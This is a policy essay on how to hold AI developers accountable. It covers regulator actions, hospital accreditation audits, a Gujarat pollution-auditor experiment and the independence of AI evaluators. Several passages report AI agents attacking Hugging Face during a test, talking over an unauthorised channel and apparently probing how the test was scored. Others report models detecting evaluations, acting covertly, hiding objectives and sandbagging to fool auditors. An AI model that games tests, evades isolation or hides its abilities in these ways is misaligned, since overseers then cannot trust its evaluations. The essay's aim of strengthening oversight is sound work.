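The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can investigate AI developers under existing law. It opened a probe of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer and subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, and that the agency also plans to question senior executives under oath.

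The FTC can therefore get evidence that no customer could demand. It acts against unfair or deceptive practices, but it doesn't issue licences that it could suspend, and it doesn't approve models before release. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties, but usually only if the company has broken an existing rule or order. A settlement can also require a company to delete its models. In 2021, the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face recognition models it had built with users' pictures.

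#### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. He wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports.

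Bonta's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told the office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure refers to reported losses of control, not confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on the claims.

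The size of any penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it instead counted a million misled consumers, the penalty would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models may matter more, but it could take years unless the judge grants one before trial.

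### Why a regulator might fail

Critics of public regulation doubt that officials know enough to judge frontier AI. Developers have the best information and pay far more than governments do. Policy Gradients, published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, favours the FRONTIER Act partly because it uses private specialists' expertise and capacity and leaves the Commerce Department to license them and intervene in emergencies. But to do those jobs, officials still need enough expertise to tell a good assessor from a bad one, and to decide within days whether an assessor's warning justifies stopping a company's most valuable project.

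Rules also become outdated quickly. Fathom argues that writing "the perfect rules" and freezing them in place won't work. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, made a similar point when he opposed a proposal to block state AI laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The FRONTIER Act has a similar problem, even though it leaves testing methods to the assessors. The bill would let officials raise its computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, those models would fall outside the law until Congress changed it. The European Commission can raise or lower its own threshold.

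A regulator can also come to serve the industry it oversees, which economists call capture. Officials may hope for jobs at the companies or depend on them for technical advice. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people. As a remedy for capture, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations and the right to sue. The FRONTIER Act would give some of these powers to state attorneys general, who could choose to receive reports and seek penalties, but advocacy groups would see only the redacted versions.

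Political direction may be the most immediate danger in the United States. President Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The FTC's chairman sits on the White House AI task force, which Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* described as more concerned with American industry leadership than with regulation. In July the FTC sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules override some state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Yet the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October, so its leaders' politics haven't kept it from investigating.

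A government can also use its powers too aggressively. A federal judge found that the defence department had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The FRONTIER Act guards against this by requiring the Secretary to justify a final emergency order in writing and, if the developer asks, at a hearing. The developer could then go to court, and Congress would receive a copy of every order. The Act has no similar safeguard against inaction. If an assessor reported an imminent catastrophe and the Secretary disagreed or didn't want to act, nobody else could issue the emergency order, although state attorneys general could sue over breaches of the developer's other duties.

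## Whether outside assessors find serious failures

Regulators who act on an assessor's warnings and buyers who rely on someone else's audit both need the assessor to notice dangers. Hospitals offer the best evidence on how often this happens, because for decades a second team of inspectors visited some US hospitals soon after the accreditor had left.

### The second inspection

Medicare calls these second visits validation surveys. A state agency inspects the whole hospital within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without knowing what the accreditor found. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, then compares the two sets of findings. It looks for serious failures, meaning breaches of a whole Medicare condition, such as adequate nursing or infection control.

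The best-known analysis of the results is *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. It covered 500 Joint Commission-accredited hospitals that states inspected in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. State inspectors found serious failures in 157 hospitals. The Joint Commission had not found a comparable problem in 123 of them (78%).

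Just over half of the missed failures concerned buildings and fire safety. At one Alabama hospital, several exits had no emergency lighting and nobody had done the yearly inspection of the fire alarms and extinguishers. These faults were obvious, but the Joint Commission let hospitals assess their own compliance with the fire code, while state agencies usually inspected fire safety separately. The Joint Commission's surveyors also recorded no outstanding fault if a hospital was following a correction plan the commission had approved, so some of the "missed" failures may have been known problems awaiting repair.

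The Joint Commission did better on patient care, but still missed 80 of 134 serious failures. It caught nine out of ten failures in how hospitals organised their medical staff, which largely concerns bylaws and lines of responsibility, but missed nine out of ten on patients' rights, 10 of 17 on nursing and 9 of 15 on infection control. This partly supports the suspicion that assessors mainly find problems that appear in written records. The Alabama case doesn't fit, because a missing fire inspection should show up in those records.

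### What the Joint Commission said in reply

Dennis O'Leary, then president of the Joint Commission, accused GAO of using "erroneous, alarming statistics". He pointed out that the hospitals had met 98% of the Medicare conditions that states checked, and that GAO had ignored problems the Joint Commission found and the states didn't. He also argued that the miss rate makes successful accreditors look bad. An accreditor that gets hospitals to fix almost everything would still have a miss rate of 100%, because the few failures that appear afterwards all count as missed.

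GAO replied that state inspectors were unlikely to find faults that hospitals had already fixed. It also said that CMS experts had judged whether each failure probably existed when the accreditor visited, and had discussed disputed cases with the Joint Commission.

O'Leary was right about the arithmetic. Suppose that 100 hospitals have serious failures. The accreditor finds 60 of them, and 50 of those make repairs before the state arrives. The state then finds 50 deficient hospitals, 40 of which the accreditor missed. The miss rate is 80%, even though the accreditor caught most of the original 100. The 78% figure therefore doesn't mean that the Joint Commission missed 78% of all hospitals with serious failures. But those 40 hospitals still have serious failures that the accreditor missed, as did the 123 hospitals in GAO's study.

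GAO warned that its results applied only to the 500 hospitals in the sample, because CMS had not given every accredited hospital the same chance of selection. In 2002, CMS chose 235 hospitals and got usable comparisons from only 112. The state inspections were also an inconsistent benchmark. Inspectors in California, Illinois and Ohio found serious failures in more than 45% of their surveys, those in Florida and New York in less than 10%, and those in Louisiana in none. Hospitals probably don't differ that much between states, so some state teams must have missed failures as well.

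### How the disparity rate can mislead

CMS summarises an accreditor's performance as a disparity rate:

$$\text{disparity rate} = \frac{\text{surveys with a serious failure that the accreditor missed}}{\text{all validation surveys}}$$

In an example from GAO, states survey 200 hospitals and find serious failures in 60, of which the accreditor had caught 22. The disparity rate is

$$\frac{60 - 22}{200} = 19\%.$$

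Now suppose that the next 200 surveys find only 30 deficient hospitals, and that the accreditor had caught 5. The rate falls to

$$\frac{30 - 5}{200} = 12.5\%.$$

The accreditor caught 37% of the deficient hospitals the first time and 17% the second, despite an apparent improvement of a third.

This happens because the disparity rate is the share of hospitals with serious failures multiplied by the share of those hospitals whose failures the accreditor missed. In the example, 30% × 63% gives 19%, and 15% × 83% gives 12.5%. An accreditor can therefore have a lower disparity rate because hospitals became safer, because it surveys a safer kind of facility, or because state inspectors became less thorough.

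At the time of GAO's study, CMS could review an accreditor's approval if the accreditor had missed serious failures at 20% or more of facilities. A CMS official told GAO that the agency based this threshold on what it thought Congress would accept, not on evidence. If fewer than 20% of facilities have a serious failure, an accreditor can miss every one and stay below the threshold.

This happens in practice. The table combines GAO's figures with those in CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). The last column is calculated from the counts.

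| Facilities and fiscal year | Validation surveys | Serious failures found by the state | Missed by the accreditor | Disparity rate | Share of deficient facilities missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, 2000–2002 | 500 | 157 | 123 | 25% | 78% |
| Hospitals, 2019 | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Home health agencies, 2019 | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |
| Hospices, 2019 | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
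| Hospitals, 2020 | 40 | 19 | 18 | 45% | 95% |

In 2019, accreditors missed seven of every eight deficient hospitals and the same proportion of deficient home health agencies. The disparity rate, which counts these misses as a share of all facilities sampled, was 42% for hospitals and 8% for home health agencies. CMS explained that states find fewer serious failures in home care because there is no building to inspect. Accreditors missed all six deficient hospices, but the disparity rate for hospices was still under 20%.

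### The rate since 2004

The hospital rate rose after GAO's study. Plunkett's *Increased CMS Oversight Puts Pressure on AOs to Spot Problems* reports rates of 38% in fiscal year 2014, 39% in 2015 and 46% in 2016. The 2020 figure of 45% comes from surveys completed before March, when the pandemic stopped them, and CMS carried out none in 2021.

Small changes in the rate mean little, because with 40 surveys even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points on either side of 45%. CMS also counts a hospital as missed even if the accreditor caught four of its five serious failures. GAO's count for 2000 to 2002 appears to have been more lenient, which would explain some of the rise. Still, the rate has stayed around 40% or more, and the recent misses involved patient care almost as often as buildings.

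Measuring the problem did little to fix it. The Joint Commission exceeded the 20% threshold in all three years that GAO studied, but CMS could only make recommendations because the Joint Commission's authority came directly from Congress. Congress ended that status in 2008. GAO asked CMS to improve the formula and survey at least 5% of accredited hospitals each year. CMS closed both requests without acting on them, saying it lacked the money.

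CMS has since changed its method. In a pilot that began in 2018, observers accompanied the accreditor's surveyors and scored their work instead of conducting a second inspection. CMS paused the pilot in 2019 and resumed an improved version in fiscal year 2024, and a Medicare rule issued in 2026 phases out the old look-back surveys. According to the Joint Commission, contractors now submit worksheets on what they observed, and CMS counts a serious failure as missed if the contractor identified it and the accreditor didn't. In February 2024, CMS (2024) proposed to revise the calculation.

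Watching the surveyors at work addresses a long-standing complaint, reported by Plunkett, that a fault found 60 days later might not have existed during the accreditor's visit. But GAO noted that state nursing home inspectors may work more attentively when federal inspectors are watching them. If the disparity rate falls under the new method, accreditors may have improved, or they may only be more careful when observed. Rates from the two methods therefore shouldn't be put on the same trend line.

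### What changes while inspectors are in the building

Hospitals also behave differently under observation. The Joint Commission later stopped announcing its survey dates, which let researchers study the effect of a visit without months of preparation beforehand.

Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, examined Medicare admissions at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. They compared 244,787 patients admitted during a survey week with about 1.46 million admitted in the three weeks before and after. Of the patients admitted during surveys, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. Adjusting for differences between the patients narrowed the gap to 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). At major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was 0.38 points.

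A gap of 0.12 percentage points is about one fewer death per 830 admissions, or roughly 290 fewer deaths among the patients admitted during survey weeks. The confidence interval is wide, from about 25 to about 540 fewer deaths. To test whether chance could explain the result, Barnett and colleagues assigned random survey dates to the hospitals 1,000 times, and the real drop was larger than 99.5% of those produced by the random dates. Mortality returned to its earlier level when the surveyors left.

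Nobody knows what the staff did differently. Infections with *C. difficile*, deaths after cardiac arrest and two standard measures of patient safety did not change significantly. Barnett told Harvard Medical School that he suspected the staff were reacting the way drivers do when they see a police car and slow down.

The study suggests that surveyors see a hospital at slightly better than its usual standard, even when they arrive without warning. Staff can't rehearse for an unannounced visit, but they can still react once it begins. The hospitals' national trade association, AHA (2024), wanted to keep same-day notice of a survey and a few "black-out" dates on which surveyors would not come. With a few hours' warning, a hospital might be able to tidy a ward or find a missing log, but it couldn't install emergency lighting.

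To learn what happens on an ordinary day, an assessor needs evidence from days when nobody expected a visit. For an AI developer, that means stored records of what its models and staff did.

### The Hugging Face attack

Records of that kind were essential after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI established on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

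OpenAI, METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and Redwood Research (an AI safety group) published separate, detailed reports on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the reports found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

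On 16 July, an outsider with only public information could have known that someone had attacked Hugging Face. To learn that hundreds of agents had been coordinating, they would have needed to read the agents' messages in the test records.

The outside reviews were still useful. METR's conclusion about the agents' motive helps in choosing a fix, because better protection of the answers would do little to stop agents that were interested in the scoring. But METR and Redwood were investigating an attack that had already happened. Their reports show that outsiders with good access can explain a serious failure, which is easier than predicting one.

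### Models that recognise a test

Prediction relies mostly on tests, and AI models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts as coming from one or the other. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human comparison group scored 0.92.

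*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. The study, by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, measured covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from a user. Anti-scheming training cut the rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen that belief, and more common when they removed it. The researchers couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

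The *International AI Safety Report 2026* said it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. In the same month, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's safety tests, reported that Apollo had declined to give a formal assessment. The model had mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. A less careful assessor might have reported the good behaviour as a pass.

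A hypothetical example shows how large the error could be. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. It recognises 80% of an assessor's tests, and mistakes 10% of real situations for tests. The misbehaviour rates are

$$0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 2.8\% \quad \text{in the assessment, and}$$

$$0.1 \times 1\% + 0.9 \times 10\% = 9.1\% \quad \text{in real use.}$$

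The assessor would underestimate the problem by a factor of three. More of the same tests would only make the wrong estimate more precise, so the assessor would need more realistic tests or records of real use.

Hospital staff seem to give slightly better care when they are under inspection, but a model may behave worse in a test than in real use. If METR is right about the Hugging Face attack, the agents did more harm because of their interest in how the test was scored. An assessor therefore can't correct for the effect of being tested by assuming that real behaviour is somewhat worse than the results suggest.

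### Finding a failure before it does harm

After an incident, investigators know roughly where to look. Before one, an assessor has to choose among thousands of possible problems, many of them rare. If an agent does something dangerous once in every 1,000 tasks, an assessor who runs 500 tasks has a

$$0.999^{500} \approx 61\%$$

chance of seeing nothing wrong. A developer whose customers run 100,000 tasks should expect the dangerous behaviour about 100 times.

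Outside assessors sometimes find serious problems before a model is released. In 2025, Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it because it deceived people too readily in the tests. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card and released a later version. Apollo could give the warning only because Anthropic had shared an unfinished model.

It's hard to know how often assessors miss such problems, because nobody runs validation surveys of AI assessors. Researchers have instead planted a fault to see who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate without telling them what it was. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could query the model but not examine its internal workings or training data, did not.

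Assessors did worse in a harder version, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained some of five models to hide their abilities during tests, and the assessors could not reliably tell which ones were underperforming on purpose. Tests that relied only on the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one.

These experiments were very small and covered models rather than companies. But they avoid the main weakness of the hospital comparisons, because the researchers knew which faults were present and didn't need a second inspector to find them. A body that designates AI assessors could give applicants similar exercises, including some with false entries planted in company records, and publish the share of faults each applicant found. This would measure detection directly, but only for the kinds of failure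 that someone had thought to plant.

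## Whether assessors stay independent of those they assess

An assessor can find a serious failure and still leave it out of the report. Most assessors rely on the organisation they examine for fees, future contracts or access, so they have reasons to be lenient. The best test of how much this dependence matters comes from factories in western India.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its highly polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit, which most of them buy from private firms. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the factory's waste water and smoke, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the regulator changed how auditors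 got work and were paid.

The old system had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

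The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random 240 stayed in the old system. The other 233 entered a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the factory.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
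4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at some factories in the old system, so Duflo and colleagues could compare what auditors reported with what came out of the pipes and chimneys. The table is derived from their estimates for all pollutants combined.

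| System | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | Gap (false reports of compliance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports. In the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings for airborne particles fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the engineers' readings did. The auditors seem to have been inventing figures that would pass without attracting attention.

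Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories in the new one. So the improvement came from the same firms telling the truth more often when they had less to gain from lying, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group inflated the average cut, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings. Factories had reason to care about an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to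 about 10% of them in the year before the study.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If nobody checked the results, a factory could still offer a bribe to an auditor who was paid a higher flat fee. If checks were the only change, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency, because factories would still hire them. And an auditor assigned at random would still cut corners if the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements.

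The evidence about the accuracy bonus is weaker. The bonus began a year after the other changes, and pollution readings in the new system then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. But no group of factories had the other three changes without the bonus, so something else that changed that year could explain part of the jump.

### Medicare's new rule for accreditors

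American hospitals also choose and pay their own accreditors, and some accreditors sell advice to the hospitals they inspect. CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)*, a rule issued in June 2026, restricts the sale of such advice. It applies to nine accreditors that together cover more than 9,000 hospitals and other providers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting*.

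An accreditor may not sell consulting to a health care provider before its first survey, during the last 12 months of a 36-month accreditation, or in response to a complaint about the provider. The provider can still hire an unrelated consultant at any time. The rule allows an accreditor to earn consulting fees from a hospital for the first 24 months of each cycle, stop for a year and then inspect it.

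The rule also requires accreditors to have conflict-of-interest policies and their surveyors to disclose relevant relationships every year, according to MLO's *CMS Administrator Dr. Mehmet Oz*. An owner or employee of the accreditor who has ties to a hospital can't take part in that hospital's survey, help decide the result or see the records.

Other provisions leave surveyors less room for leniency. AAMC's *CMS Issues Final Rule on Accrediting Organization Oversight* reports that accreditors' survey methods and staff training must match those of state inspectors. CMS's (2026) announcement of the rule adds that Medicare's own conditions would be the baseline for every accreditor's standards. If two accreditors must apply the same standard in the same way, a hospital gains less by switching to the more lenient one.

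An accreditor that performs badly when CMS observes its surveys will have 10 business days to submit a correction plan, which will be public. Nobody may tell a hospital about a survey before the team arrives. Some hospitals had told CMS that they knew when to expect surveyors, because the accreditor either came in the same week or month of every cycle or contacted them about a payment shortly beforehand.

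The consulting limits apply from June 2027. *CMS Posts AO Oversight Final Rule with Comment* (2026), a notice from the accreditor CHAP, gives 16 June 2027 as the effective date of the whole rule, but Fierce Healthcare reported that other parts took effect in June 2026.

It's too early to know whether the rule will work. Like the Gujarat experiment, it adds checks on the assessors, but it still lets hospitals choose and pay them. Duflo and colleagues would expect that to weaken the checks, because an accreditor with a reputation for leniency could still attract customers. But an accreditor whose failings become public risks losing Medicare's approval, and with it most of its value to hospitals.

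### What the AI companies have agreed

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

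Both companies have had some control over earlier reports. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, also drawing on Reuters, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public data. According to the article, the researchers said the main conclusions hadn't changed.

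#### Anthropic's three tiers

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes a three-tier system for outside evaluators that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. Those in the third tier have similar publication rights and roughly the same access as an employee.

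Only METR has reached the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae. The METR staff can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, generally, model designs. Anthropic can insist on redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

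Anthropic compares hosting independent evaluators to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company accepts the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. SecureBio therefore has a reason to avoid annoying Anthropic while working on its findings.

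Anthropic has also chosen Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test its models and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Faculty's role is hard to reconcile with that standard because of Accenture's ties to Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that it and Accenture were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that each company has also committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, but other coverage of the announcement doesn't confirm that figure.

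Accenture, which owns Faculty, would lose business if a damning report drove customers away from Claude, even if Anthropic paid Faculty nothing for the assessment. Accenture could keep Faculty's assessors separate from its own sales staff, but both groups would still work for the same owner. Medicare's rule bars an accreditor's employees from taking part in surveys of hospitals they have ties to, but no similar rule applies to AI.

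#### OpenAI's four evaluators

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in November, in the same week that California sued it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
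- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training to help find and fix problems.

Depending on the assessment, evaluators may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. Goodfire's position differs from the others' because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It will publish what it discovers, but it will also help build the models. If a model it had helped to debug later failed, Goodfire would be a poor choice to investigate the failure.

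This table compares the terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Faculty at Anthropic | OpenAI's four evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR takes no fee | Not reported | Not reported; its parent has large commercial ties to Anthropic | METR takes no fee; not reported for the others |
| Who chooses the questions | METR controls its methods and criteria | The review covers one chapter of a report | Broad topics announced; details still open in October | Each has an agreed topic |
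| What the assessor sees | About what internal risk staff see, with three main exclusions | Less than METR | Less than METR | Internal material that each assessment needs |
| Who can block publication | Nobody, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Anthropic | Anthropic reserves approval over new evaluators' reports | OpenAI says it doesn't approve full texts, but it redacts confidential information |
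| Who can end the work | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The last row gives little detail, but it matters because a developer that can't veto a report can still punish an assessor by cancelling the next assessment. Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which a refusal of access would count against the developer, but an assessor can use that remedy only if it is willing to give up its relationship with the developer.

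#### Signs of independence so far

METR has published an unfavorable finding about a company that gave it access. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In a post about the review, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

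METR and Anthropic kept working together afterwards. METR's *Updates* lists two more reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting, from October and November, and a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring that found several new weaknesses. So a developer can choose an assessor and still get criticism it doesn't want. But METR takes no fee for evaluations and has an unusually strong reputation to protect, so its conduct isn't good evidence of how a commercial firm would behave if most of its income came from two or three developers.

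RBC-Ukraine reports that more than 200 scientists and researchers signed an open letter calling for assessors to have full independence, broad access to models, and protection against retaliation by the companies. On 14 October, METR separately proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose limits on access. The request for private interviews had become more pressing that month because OpenAI had just dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation.

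### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October. All three worked on teams concerned with safety or with making models follow human intentions, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research while they investigated the attack, and Balesni was also involved.

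OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired more than once broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that their misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluation group. It described a "significant breach of trust", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

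The three employees believe the stated reasons were pretexts. Korbak said a manager told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said he had heard that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

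OpenAI hasn't published evidence for its account, and it may have legal reasons not to. METR declined to comment. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the three broke reasonable rules, lost their jobs for being too open with assessors, or both.

In a letter to OpenAI's leadership, they asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning, and let its safety researchers talk openly with outsiders. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. They also feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from METR. It hasn't done so, and METR was among the four evaluators it signed up in November.

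But the dismissals may still make assessments worse. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the letter's request that OpenAI set out "how employees may work with external safety organizations". Without clear rules, an engineer who knows about a problem has to guess whether they will lose their job for telling an assessor. Many will say nothing, whatever the real reason for the dismissals, and even an assessor with full freedom to publish can't report what it hasn't been told.

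A written rule could fix part of this by naming the assessors staff may speak to, listing the few subjects that are off limits, and requiring the company to give written reasons before it disciplines anyone over such a conversation. The company could still protect secrets, but it would have to say which secret the employee had revealed.

### What the remedies would cost

#### Random assignment

Random assignment prevents a developer from choosing a lenient assessor, but it requires several assessors who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all measuring the same pollutants by standard methods. AI assessors are more specialised. Biosecurity experts would be the wrong people to test whether a model hides its intentions, and if only two groups can do that work, a developer still has a 50% chance of getting the one it prefers.

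Random checks may be more practical. A developer could choose its assessor, and a public body could randomly select the launches, logs and decisions to examine. The public body could also pay a second team to repeat a random share of the work, as in Gujarat.

The strength of that deterrent depends on how reliably the second team can expose a false report. Suppose that a lenient report would win an assessor another contract with a profit of $1 million, and that a second team repeats 20% of assessments. If $d$ is the chance that the repeat exposes the leniency and $L$ is what the assessor would then lose, honesty pays when

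$$0.2 \times d \times L > \$1\text{ million}.$$

$d$ might be 0.9 for pollution, because an engineer can measure again, and the assessor would then need more than $5.6 million at stake. With AI, a competent second team could easily miss the same problem, so $d$ might be only 0.3. The assessor would then need more than $16.7 million at stake, which may exceed a small firm's whole future profit. Repeat assessments would work better on tests that someone can rerun exactly than on judgements about a company's safety culture.

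#### Pooled fees

California's SB 813 bars payment that depends on the result, but an assessor can still hope that a favorable report will bring repeat business. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and another that charged investors. The two agencies disagreed more about a company when the agency that charged companies had more business at stake.

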